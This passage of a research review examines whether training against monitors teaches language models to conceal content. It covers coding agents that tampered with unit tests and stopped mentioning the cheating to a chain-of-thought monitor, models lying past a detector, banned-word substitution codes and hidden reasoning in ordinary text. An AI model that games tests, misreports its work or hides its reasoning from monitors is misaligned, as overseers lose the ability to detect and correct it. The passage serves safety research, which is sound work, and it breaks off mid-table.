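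Some errors in a reward make the penalty almost useless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors aren't extremely rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with no real improvement and a divergence close to zero. It does this by occasionally producing a hugely overrated text. For example, if a text gets 1,000 points by mistake and its share of the output rises from 0.01% to 1%, the average reward rises by about 10, while the divergence is less than 0.05.

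The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, and their theorem doesn't apply to a reward with an upper limit. A segment filter's penalty has such a limit, because a text can't get fewer than zero flags. So the larger danger with a filter is a modest exploit like the one in the digit example, which earns a few points and loses little.

### When the forbidden content earns a reward

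In the toxicity experiments, nothing rewarded the model for being toxic. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the opposite case, in which an undetected lie was rewarded more than the truth. They built 65,000 examples in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened at a company whose internal log records an incident. A truthful answer scored 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1.

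If the detector catches a fraction $p$ of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns $2(1-p) - p$ on average, which is more than 1 only when $p$ is below a third. A model that learns which lies the detector misses can earn close to 2 even against a much better detector. Whether training finds those lies depends on how much it explores. Some models trained with reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. Models trained on a fixed set of answers instead of their own attempts lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Reinforcement learning also produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or the KL penalty was strong enough.

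Here the forbidden content did survive, and in plain language. The models contradicted the facts in their instructions, and a separate language model could tell this from their answers. The models had learned to exploit the detector's mistakes, so they didn't need to encode the content. This makes it more plausible that a model would keep content that earns a reward, but it also suggests that a model trained against a segment filter might learn to exploit the filter's errors on single segments before it learned to use the boundaries between them.

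Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that models learned to evade monitors that evaluate single tokens much more readily than they learned to evade those that pool evidence over the text.

A direct test would train a model against a filter that checks one window of text at a time, while rewarding the model when the whole text conveys what the filter forbids. None of the experiments described so far did this, and neither did the training of OpenAI's coding agents, whose monitor read their reasoning. Someone may have run such a test elsewhere. The table shows how the closest experiments differ from it.

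| Experiment | What the classifier reads | Trained by reinforcement learning | Reward for forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Team | Whole response | Yes | None intended |
| Welbl and colleagues | Whole continuation | No | None |
| Zhao and colleagues, two-token task | Prompt and whole output | Yes | None |
| Cundy and Gleave | Activations at the end of the answer | In some runs | Yes |
| Gupta and Jenner | Activations across the answer | Yes | Yes |

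Gupta and Jenner's design comes closest, since it rewards the content of the complete answer and penalises detection by a separate monitor. But they rewarded harmful answers on purpose and describe the work as a stress test of the monitors, not a forecast of ordinary training. Their monitors use the model's activations, and a filter that uses only the text of one segment might be easier to evade.

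## OpenAI's coding agents: what did training against a monitor teach?

OpenAI trained a language model against a monitor that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents small software projects that failed some unit tests, which are automatic checks that a piece of code does what it should. An agent earned its reward when all the tests passed, whether it got there by fixing the code or by tampering with the tests.

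### What the reasoning gave away

In one part of the work, OpenAI used GPT-4o only to monitor for cheating while it trained a stronger model, its most advanced at the time. The stronger model discovered two cheats that worked on nearly every task. One quit the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both left recognisable code, so the team could count them with a simple text search and calculate what share GPT-4o had caught.

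| What GPT-4o read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The reasoning made such a difference because the agent often stated its plans there, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". Baker and colleagues suggest that it did this because code that skips tests becomes a more probable continuation once the model has written that it will try to skip them. Nothing in the reward discouraged the agent from writing such plans.

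How much access to the reasoning helps also depends on the monitor. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught only 12% of the cheats with the same access. In two examples that the team published, GPT-4o detected the cheating but excused it, once because the agent had also written some working code.

The monitor's verdicts weren't part of the reward in this run, but engineers used them to find and fix the flaws that made cheating possible. Baker and colleagues point out that even this use of the monitor puts slight pressure on the model, because training can still reinforce cheats that the monitor misses. They had found no evidence of this effect.

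### The monitor joins the reward

For the next experiment, the team trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task and made cheating easy and measurable. The agent could edit the tests and the testing software, although its instructions prohibited this. An attempt counted as cheating if the project passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected results into the code, so the count is a lower bound.

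A baseline agent, rewarded only for passing the tests, cheated more and more as training went on. It also wrote openly about the cheating in its reasoning. GPT-4o, now reading only that reasoning, caught almost all of the cheating by the middle of training.

A second agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. With the rewards simplified to 1 and 0, the two schemes look like this:

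| Attempt | Baseline reward | Reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Under the scheme with the monitor, silent cheating earns as much reward as an honest solution. On a task too hard for the agent, only silent cheating earns any reward. As in the story about the secret digit, a harsher penalty wouldn't change this.

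The agent trained with the monitor produced more honest solutions than the baseline throughout training, and it cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that the penalty didn't stop most of the misbehaviour. The share of the agent's cheating that the monitor caught fell almost to zero, so a developer relying only on the monitor's flags would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

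Baker and colleagues present these results as curves, but a smaller experiment provides exact figures. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to pass visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. They then picked a version that cheated often and concealed it. This version cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating while flagging 2.9% of the other attempts. The monitor was therefore less likely to flag an attempt if it involved cheating. In 1,000 attempts, it would catch about 12 of 863 cheats and raise about 4 false alarms. Because the team chose this version for its concealment, the figures show that a small model can hide this much cheating, but not that it usually does.

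The same team introduced the task in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). The model sees two tests while the researchers hold back a third, and code that passes only the visible two counts as cheating. That paper also reports that a model's reasoning can stop revealing what the model does even when the reward doesn't include a monitor, so a comparison with an unpenalised agent is essential. In OpenAI's experiment, the unpenalised agent's reasoning still revealed its cheating, so the penalty probably caused the other agent's reasoning to stop doing so.

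### Thirty-two attempts per task

An operator can also leave the monitor out of training and use it afterwards, discarding flagged solutions and letting the agent try again. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 attempts per task.

From the middle of training onward, the baseline agent often used up all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor accepted. If attempts are independent and the monitor flags 90% of them on a task, all 32 fail only about 3% of the time. At 98%, all 32 fail about half the time. The baseline agent must therefore have written about cheating in nearly every attempt at those tasks. The agent trained with the monitor could always produce an accepted solution, and rejecting flagged attempts barely changed its results because there were hardly any to reject.

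Early in training, the agent trained with the monitor gave more honest solutions than the baseline, and its accepted solutions were cheats no more often than the baseline's. About a quarter of the way through, the share of cheats among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed low.

Both agents faced the same monitor in this comparison, but its verdicts had changed only one agent's weights. This is good evidence for the first of the four conditions for learning to hide. The drawback of keeping the monitor out of training was that many tasks got no answer.

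Stopping a quarter of the way through the run would have produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than the baseline. But the team could find that point only because they had a separate way of counting cheats, and nothing suggests the change would come at the same stage in another run. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues advise against applying strong pressure to the reasoning of advanced models.

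### A plan that didn't need writing down

OpenAI's summary quotes reasoning from both agents. The baseline agent writes that it can skip all the tests by adding a function, then adds it. The monitor-trained agent reasons for several paragraphs about a counter with the wrong value. It proposes a fix, mentions in its last few words that the test could be adapted instead, and then deletes the check from the test.

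The second passage reads like clumsy but ordinary debugging, with almost nothing about cheating. In the terms used for the secret digit, this is omission, but the consequences are different. Leaving the digit out of a story makes the story harmless, because the digit was the forbidden content. A plan to cheat is only evidence of something the agent does elsewhere, so the agent can leave out the plan and still cheat.

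Encoding would require a reader who uses the text. Apart from the monitor, the only reader of the reasoning was the agent itself, and it didn't need a written plan to cheat. Deleting a check takes a line or two, and a model can decide to do that while writing the code. Baker and colleagues say that cheats this simple could go undetected only because the monitor didn't see the agent's actions, and that more complex cheats may be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. They also think a model might eventually learn a private language for its reasoning, but they did not observe this.

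Omission is also much easier to find by trial and error than a code, because an agent that often cheats will sometimes cheat without mentioning it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cheat, writing the expected test results into the code, to distinguish the reasoning needed to understand a task from the reasoning needed to decide to cheat. An agent may need written reasoning to understand a hard task and realise that it can't solve it, but none to decide on a simple cheat. The plan has to appear in the agent's reasoning only if the cheat requires many planning steps in a row. Bürger and colleagues expect monitors to work in such cases, provided that training hasn't put pressure on the reasoning. They cite earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, probably of this type, in which monitors caught nearly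 everything.

Their own results show that even when a model needs its reasoning to answer correctly, that reasoning can leave out facts that influenced the answer. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, diagnose thyroid conditions, and kept only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. Then they removed one fact about the patient and measured how often the model still got the answer right. If it is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the right answers. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers and another item in the record at least 24%, but the model almost never gave either as a reason in its reasoning.

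The team also tested whether the model added these facts only at the end. They took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the other item, so most of the influence must have worked through the reasoning without appearing in it. The reward had not included a monitor, the information was harmless, and a slight bias spread over many steps is quite different from a plan with several parts. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that when a model needs to reason to reach an answer, whatever shapes the reasoning will be readable in it.

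### Reading all of the reasoning and none of the code

Unlike a segment filter, GPT-4o received the agent's complete chain of thought at once. If an agent had scattered its plan over ten paragraphs, GPT-4o would still have received all ten together. The experiment therefore can't show whether training teaches a model to use the boundaries between segments.

The monitor read the agent's reasoning but not its code, so the agent could pass by keeping every sign of cheating in the code. A segment filter reads all of the text, so to pass, a model would have to omit, dilute or encode the forbidden content.

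Position within the reasoning can matter too. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes a coding experiment in which monitors penalised agents for settling on an answer early. Some agents passed by settling on it later, and still cheated. This is closer to the question about segments, since training moved the decision past a fixed point in the text. But the agents had to move it only once, to a part of the text the monitor didn't check.

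### Rewarding obscurity directly

OpenAI later went further and rewarded a model more when its reasoning made its later actions hard to predict. This was one run in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which changed the reward in one of the company's standard training set-ups, using models the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The reward didn't require a code, but reasoning in one would have been an excellent way to earn it, because the model could still have used its reasoning while nobody else could follow it.

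The team measured the effect with 13 evaluations. In each, a monitor tries to detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task. The score is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor lets pass. A monitor that guesses by tossing a coin therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

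The score dropped sharply, mainly because the model wrote far less. Short reasoning gives a monitor less evidence, and Guan and colleagues found across many models that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. But length doesn't explain the whole drop, because the score kept falling after the reasoning stopped getting shorter partway through training. By then, some of the reasoning consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". The team thinks this is probably not steganography but says it is hard to rule out.

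If the model writes "Weasel" whatever it is about to do, the word carries no information. The model has a small code only if it writes one word before cheating and another before honest work, and swapping the words changes what it does. Bürger and colleagues note that a model can also work on a problem while writing unrelated words, because each token it writes gives it another round of computation. In that case, a monitor of the text would have no message to decode.

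In a single run, a model rewarded for obscurity first learned to write less, which is another case of omission. This is weak evidence against codes, because Guan and colleagues didn't vary the settings and say they make no strong claims. The result also depends on the tasks. Writing less hurts performance little when a model can do the task with little reasoning, but on harder tasks the lost performance might outweigh the reward for obscurity.

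Another run penalised the model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Monitoring became slightly less effective on one of the 13 evaluations, which used impossible coding tasks, but the overall score didn't fall. Guan and colleagues suspect that the three topics seldom came up in training, so the penalty rarely applied.

### Accidental grading of released models

OpenAI has since accidentally applied such pressure. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an automated check in 2026 found that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had graded the models' reasoning despite a company policy against it. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read these models but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

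Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of OpenAI's evidence. Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and the monitoring score that Guan and colleagues developed stayed about the same. OpenAI also ran experiments in which grading did not change various features of a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any released model had. Redwood Research says that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the news of the accidental grading.

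The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research imagines that the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of these, or 15 in a million of all attempts, and that the grader marked it down. In a very large run, this might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and the monitoring score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning hadn't changed. The review puts the chance that the accident suppressed statements of this general kind at perhaps 3%. The features OpenAI tested might also change at a different speed from the ones that matter most.

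### Concealment on new tasks

A model that learns to keep quiet about one kind of cheating might also keep quiet about others. Researchers tested this in 2026 on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with leaked information that the model's instructions told it to ignore:

- scores from a grader, which favoured a wrong answer
- the user's own opinion about the answer
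- a narrow set of tests that an incorrect program would pass
- a benefit to the user from choosing the immoral option

The model earned a reward for giving the answer that the leak pointed to, and another language model penalised it for revealing that it had used the leak. In some runs the penalty applied to the reasoning, and in others only to a summary that the model wrote after its reasoning.

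The researchers trained each model on three of the sets, mixed with 800 ordinary questions. They then tested it on the fourth set and on a new set in which the user states a false and dangerous medical belief. They repeated the training with four random seeds.

When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models used the leaks almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of the reasoning. On the new tasks they kept giving the rewarded kind of answer, again with almost no flags. The same happened when the penalty applied only to the summary. In one medical example, a model wrote as if it were unsure about basic first aid for burns and then agreed with a user who favoured essential oils. Other reasoning was empty discussion of the question's wording, or looked normal except that it kept arriving at the favoured answer. The models didn't need a code for any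 of this, because choosing a leaked answer takes no reasoning.

The published graphs show the clearest examples from the four runs, so they show that concealment can carry over but not how often it does. The tasks were also very similar, and the leak always appeared in a marked block of the prompt. When the researchers moved the leak into ordinary prose, the effect in Qwen3-8B was weaker. It appeared when the new task involved leaked scores or programs, but not when it involved the user's opinion, and the results for the fourth set diverged. The researchers list the artificial tasks and single model family as limitations, and say that their results demonstrate a failure but don't estimate how common it is.

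These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's run on three topics, where a narrow penalty had little effect. The difference may be due to how often the penalised behaviour occurred. The Qwen3 models earned rewards for it throughout training, so they constantly practised doing it without mentioning it. The three topics may have come up only occasionally in OpenAI's run.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* offers two explanations for why a penalty on one part of a text affects another. First, a model that learns to make its answers look safe may do the same with its reasoning. Second, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, and safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

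Both explanations should also apply to the segments of a single answer. If a filter flags the ninth segment, training makes the previous eight less likely too, and if the ninth passes, training reinforces whatever tended to lead up to it. A segment filter can therefore influence how a model arranges a whole text. If the model can earn its reward without writing about a forbidden subject, it may learn to start avoiding that subject several segments earlier, which is what the developers want.

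## Small models with banned words: does a penalty produce a code?

OpenAI's coding agents could leave the plan to cheat out of their reasoning because a simple cheat needs no written plan. But a model that can't reach the right answer without writing the penalised content has to give up the answer, accept the penalty or write the content in another form. Joey Skaf and colleagues deliberately set up this situation in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought...*, which first appeared in June 2025.

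*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a longer account of some of the same runs, describes when ordinary training might create this situation. The model must be able to earn the reward by cheating, a monitor must penalise the cheating, and the cheat must be too complicated for the model to work out without writing down its reasoning. The cheats in OpenAI's experiment don't meet the last requirement.

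### Three tasks and a string-matching monitor

The first task was multiplication, which the model had to break into smaller steps. In the second, a coin was turned over or left alone several times, and the model had to work out which side ended up on top. The third required theory of mind, or keeping track of what different people know or believe. For example, if Ann leaves the room before Ben moves her keys, she still thinks they are where she left them.

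The coin and multiplication runs used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The paper also used GenPRM-7B, which has 7 billion. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how much the model can change in one update. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. The researchers then subtracted a penalty that grew with the number of banned strings in the chain of thought, which a program counted by exact match. The prompt did not suggest using a code.

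In the coin runs, the penalty for $n$ banned strings was

$$1 - e^{-0.075\,n},$$

so it could never exceed the point for a correct answer. The table shows what different strategies would earn under this formula, for a model that is right 98% of the time when it reasons and half the time when it guesses.

| Strategy | Banned strings | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning, concise | 6 | 98% | 0.62 |
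| Open reasoning, wordy | 20 | 98% | 0.20 |
| No reasoning, only a guess | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reasoning in a code | 0 | 98% | 0.98 |

A model gets the most reward by reasoning in a code, but a wordy model that hasn't found one gets more by guessing than by reasoning openly. When the researchers applied the full penalty too early, the model could learn to shorten its reasoning to almost nothing, and its accuracy collapsed. They therefore applied no penalty for the first 10 training steps, then banned "Heads" and "Tails", and added the single letters "H" and "T" to the ban after step 20, when the model's reasoning was shorter.

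### Longer lists, new substitutes

In the multiplication task, the researchers tried to ban every way of writing "multiplied by". Each time they trained with a longer list, the model found something that wasn't on it.

| Banned strings | What the model wrote instead |
|---|---|
| The asterisk | "times" |
| The asterisk and "x", "mult", "times", "and", "by", "prod" | The typesetting command for a multiplication dot |
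| About 70 synonyms suggested by ChatGPT | A different character that looks like an asterisk |

These were separate training runs, which the post describes as representative of a larger number. Each substitute is an existing way of writing multiplication, or looks like one. Anyone reading the calculation could follow it, so none of the substitutes is a code in any interesting sense.

The same thing happened in a quick experiment with logic puzzles about made-up creatures. When the researchers banned the word "tumpus", the model wrote "tumpsus" and carried on with the puzzle.

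In the coin task, which has fewer convenient synonyms, the model did invent its own letters. In several runs it wrote S for heads and D for tails, in another P and D, and in another R and L. In one run it replaced "H" and "T" with different characters that looked the same.

The letters S and D may be less arbitrary than they seem. A commenter on the post suggested that they stood for "same" and "different". If the coin starts heads up, "same as at the start" means heads, so the model may have used the initials of two words that already described the situation.

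### Testing whether the letters matter

A model can write letters that have no influence on its answer, so the researchers tested whether these letters affected it. They used a model that had learned a slightly more complicated code, in which R apparently meant heads, L meant tails and S meant the same side as before. They wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves, a technique called prefilling, and let it continue. Each version of the test used the same inserted text for all 320 prompts, whatever had happened to the coin.

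| Inserted at the start of the reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |
| "Flip 1: S" | 50% |

Inserting "Flip 1:" alone did not lower accuracy, so the interruption can't explain the drop. The model's answers depended on the letters it wrote, because otherwise accuracy would have stayed near 98% in every row when the letters were changed.

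We'd expect about 50% accuracy if the model treated the inserted letter as true and the letter was right on half the prompts. On the other half, the model would start with the wrong side up and every later step would preserve the mistake, so the final answer would be wrong. But a confused model that was guessing would also be right half the time. The researchers looked through some of the outputs and thought the model was continuing from the inserted letter. They could have tested this by separately scoring the prompts where the letter happened to be right. Accuracy on those prompts should be near 98% if the model is continuing from the letter and near 50% if it is guessing. With 320 prompts, the differences between the three letters could easily be due to chance.

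The test also doesn't show that the model needed to write anything down. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* points out that a language model can in principle track such a coin internally, without writing the intermediate states. Inserting an error shows only whether the model follows the written letters or its internal calculation when the two disagree, and here it followed the letters.

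The main difference from OpenAI's result is that the coin model's answers depended on the content that the monitor penalised, and that content survived in another form. However, in the small-scale experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising something in a model's output also removed it from the reasoning, even when it was relevant to completing the task.

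### Names that never drew a penalty

Learning substitutes for particular words is of limited use to a model if the banned words change. Skaf and colleagues used the theory-of-mind task to test whether a model would learn something more general. They penalised certain names during training, then tested the model on stories whose characters had other names. They repeated the training with ten random seeds and ran the test every 96 steps.

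The model also learned to replace the new names with nicknames or filler words, although none of them had ever led to a penalty. The paper shows the extent of this in a graph and a description but gives no percentages. It concludes that the model had developed a general scheme for the whole class of names.

Extending the list afterwards may therefore achieve little, because the model may already be avoiding the words that the developer is about to add. If a model avoids ordinary names for no apparent reason, the developer can also infer that it has probably been trained against something, because writing those names openly would not have been penalised.

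Names may be unusually easy to replace. A story about three people needs only three distinct labels, which the model can make up as it reasons and then reuse, without learning in advance which label belongs to which name. A code for an open-ended subject, such as a chemical procedure, would need many more symbols with fixed meanings, and this experiment doesn't show that a model would generalise to one.

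### Why most runs failed

The code for the coin was hard to produce. When the researchers repeated the coin training with their final settings and three random seeds, only one run learned to answer correctly while avoiding the banned strings. With so few runs, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

The researchers chose these settings after earlier runs failed. Besides phasing in the penalty, they used a formula that gives the most reward for removing the last few banned strings. Going from 40 banned strings to 39 gains 0.004 points, while going from one to none gains 0.07. They also rewarded the model for varied output, at 20 times the usual strength, because in the failed runs it had ended up writing nearly the same thing every time. They didn't test which of these measures were necessary.

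The model seems to have had trouble finding a code rather than using one. When the researchers told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned to do so quickly and reliably. It also learned faster the more ready-made coded solutions they mixed into the training data. In the runs that succeeded without such help, the reward often stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply, as if the model had found a code by chance and then needed little practice. These results fit the condition that a model must produce a passing strategy by chance before training can reinforce it.

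The researchers were surprised that the model could get stuck writing "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", even though changing a single H to almost any other letter would have raised its reward. A rough calculation suggests one reason. In an answer with six such letters, each counted as 0.9 of a banned string, replacing one gains about 0.05 points. But if the unfamiliar letter makes the model lose track of the coin one time in ten, and it then guesses, the loss in accuracy cancels the gain. So even when a model can build a code one letter at a time, it may have to get through a stage that earns no extra reward.

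It is hard to say how a larger training run would change this. A few quick coin runs with a 7-billion-parameter model gave results similar to the smaller model's. But training a leading commercial model involves far more attempts, which matters a great deal when the obstacle is a rare discovery. The tasks were also so narrow that the models' outputs became nearly identical, and more varied tasks might make lucky accidents more common.

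### Substitution or steganography?

A string match is about the weakest possible filter because it ignores meaning, and a person would easily understand "times" or "tumpsus". The paper's title calls the result steganographic, but other researchers have disputed this. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* objects that the models learned to avoid flagged words while their reasoning stayed legible. It reserves the term "steganographic reasoning" for text that appears to be about something else, whereas a line such as "Flip 3: R" is obviously about a coin.

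The same paper classifies this kind of result as "encoded reasoning", which it defines as illegible but not concealed, though elsewhere it calls the reasoning legible. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the substitutes range from a plain English synonym to a letter that means nothing until someone explains it.

Skaf and colleagues answer that steganography is always defined in relation to a monitor. Text that is obvious to one reader can be invisible to another, and a program that searches for "Heads" will find no match in a row of S's and D's. The post makes the more practical point that whether a model can get past its monitor matters more than whether its method counts as pure steganography.

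This argument supports the danger better than it supports the name. The coin code would do very badly on Cachin's measure of detectability, which allows any test of the text. A model that hasn't been trained against the monitor writes "heads" and "tails" where this one writes S and D, so anyone comparing the two would notice at once. "Encoding" describes the result better, though even that word overstates what happened in the multiplication runs.

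The post is also more cautious than the paper's title. It treats the synonyms and misspellings as slight evidence that true encoded reasoning is hard to learn by reinforcement learning, at least for current models and methods. Against a weak monitor, models seem to first learn solutions that still rely on the ordinary meaning of words.

A stronger monitor might have led to a real code or to no solution. According to the comment about "same" and "different", the model itself might have recognized what the letters meant if it had been used as the monitor. The researchers trained only against fixed rules, and they name training against a language model as an obvious next step.

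### From banned strings to segments

In every successful run, the model produced text that its monitor couldn't recognise, usually by making the smallest change available. A synonym was enough in one case and a spelling mistake in another. A segment filter built on a language model would recognise most of these changes, so the smallest change that gets past it might well be a phrasing that it scores too low. These models had trouble replacing one letter, which suggests that they wouldn't easily learn to coordinate several segments.

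The experiments didn't test spreading. The monitor searched the complete chain of thought and counted every match, so moving banned words further apart would not have reduced the penalty. But spreading the same content out can get it past a segment filter with a threshold, because each segment may contain too little to trigger the filter.

The coin code does show one way in which reading in segments could make encoding easier, because even a simple substitution that a reader of the whole text could work out in a few seconds can be undecipherable from one segment. In the post's example, the letters for the six flips are S, L, R, L, S and R, followed by "Answer: Heads". A filter that reads all of this can infer that R means heads, because R is the last letter before the answer, and that L presumably means tails. If the filter also reads the prompt, it can check this guess against the list of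 flips. A segment filter that receives only "Flip 3: R, Flip 4: L" can detect that something changed between the two flips, but not which side is up.

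## Can models be trained to hide messages, and to reason in hidden form?

The letters in the coin experiment got past a list of banned words, but anyone who read the reasoning could see that the model was tracking a coin. Hiding information in ordinary-looking prose is a different task, and its difficulty depends largely on whether the model already has the information it must hide.

Suppose a model has to write a recipe and also convey which side of a coin is up. If the prompt gives the answer, the model only has to hide it. If the prompt instead lists twenty flips, the model has to work out the answer, and it may need to write down intermediate results. It can write them in an open code, as in the coin experiment, where the symbols are visible but obscure. Or it can hide each result in the wording of the recipe and read it back when it reaches the next flip. Julian Schulz and colleagues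 call this steganographic reasoning in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. A shorter name is "hidden reasoning".

| Ability | The model works something out as it writes | The text looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a known message | No | Yes |
| Reasoning in an open code | Yes | No |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes | Yes |

### Hidden messages as a by-product of the reward

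In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew and colleagues (2024) rewarded a pair of models when one model's message was useful to the other, and penalised them when an overseer detected what the message conveyed. The models began to hide information in their messages. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes this hiding as emerging from a misspecified reward, and most later papers on the subject cite *Hidden in Plain Text* for that reason.

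The team produced the effect in two ways. The first was ordinary reinforcement learning, which changed the models' weights. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second kept the weights fixed while separate models studied batches of labelled results and rewrote the instructions that the communicating models followed. Mathew and colleagues then tried to stop the hidden communication with a monitor that read the messages and a program that paraphrased them, but neither fully prevented it.

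The messages were short, carrying up to about 4.6 bits according to Karpov (2026) in *NEST*. That is enough to pick out one of 24 possibilities, and slightly more than the secret digit needs. But the figure comes from models that the researchers told to hide a message, so it doesn't measure what training taught. Karpov adds that when o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, colluded, it tended to rely on connotation rather than a true hidden code. For example, a letter might praise one candidate a little less warmly than another, and a reader with a similar sense of what the words suggest would understand the hint without a key.

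Of the experiments on hidden messages, this one comes closest to the conditions under which a filter could teach a model to hide content. The reward included a penalty for detection and a benefit for the content, which a receiver could use. The experiment didn't test whether models would divide a message between segments that a filter checks separately.

### What models can do when told to hide something

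Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, asked leading models to hide information without training them to do so. The models could get short messages past a monitor to another copy of themselves. The evidence for hidden reasoning was much weaker. In the best result, GPT-4.5 tracked something with two possible states, like a coin, through 3 to 12 changes. It was right 75.6% and 75.5% of the time with two different hiding schemes, and 72.1% of the time without one.

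Schulz and colleagues repeated this test on seven models of similar ability, because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. They noticed that the hiding prompt explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt. When they added the explanation to the baseline prompt, with no request to hide anything, accuracy rose by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. These gains are at least as large as the one Zolkowski and colleagues had reported.

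Two models still did better with one of the schemes, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up. But they weren't storing intermediate results in the text. The values they were supposed to hide were correct no more often than chance, and answers with more accurate hidden values weren't more likely to be right. The request to hide something may have helped by making the models work through the task one step at a time.

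Karpov tested whether five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could solve arithmetic problems, equations and mazes while concealing their reasoning in the answer to an unrelated question. A model could solve these problems by reasoning openly, but usually not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem without the hidden reasoning. No model succeeded on more than 11% of the problems of any type, and most pairings of a model with a problem type produced no successes.

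The models did better when they wrote 400 full stops before answering, which gives a model extra rounds of computation but no place to write intermediate results. With the full stops, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every problem it solved covertly, plus 128 more.

Hiding a known sequence of digits was much easier. Claude Opus 4.5 hid 92% of the numbers correctly when they were four digits long, 79% at eight digits, and 12% at fifty. A monitor with no information about the scheme rarely detected it. However, prompting can't show what a model might learn through training, and Karpov considers reinforcement learning the obvious next test.

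### Training each ability separately

Schulz and colleagues ran that test in 2026. Their models answered an ordinary question while also doing a side task, such as tracking a bit that each instruction either kept or flipped, as in the coin task. The team turned off the chain of thought, so the models could write notes only in the answer itself, and supplied a scheme for recording each intermediate result in the answer's surface form. In the messaging version, the prompt gave the values to hide. In the open-code version, the models had no ordinary question to answer and wrote their results as a row of unrelated words.

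A monitor, GPT-5-mini, read the answer and gave it a suspicion score $s$ from 1 to 10. With $a$ for the fraction of hidden values that a program could decode correctly, and $f$ equal to 1 if the answer had the right format and 0 otherwise, the main runs used the reward

$$R = 0.1 f + a\left(1 - \frac{s-1}{10}\right).$$

The open-code run had no monitor, so nothing reduced its reward for accuracy. For the other two abilities, a model earns 1.1 points for hiding every bit correctly in text that looks ordinary. If it writes ordinary text but guesses the hidden bits, it earns 0.6, because half the guesses are right.

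The table shows how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, did under this kind of training. Guessing would give 50%.

| Ability | Scheme supplied, five values | Scheme designed by the model, ten values |
|---|---|---|
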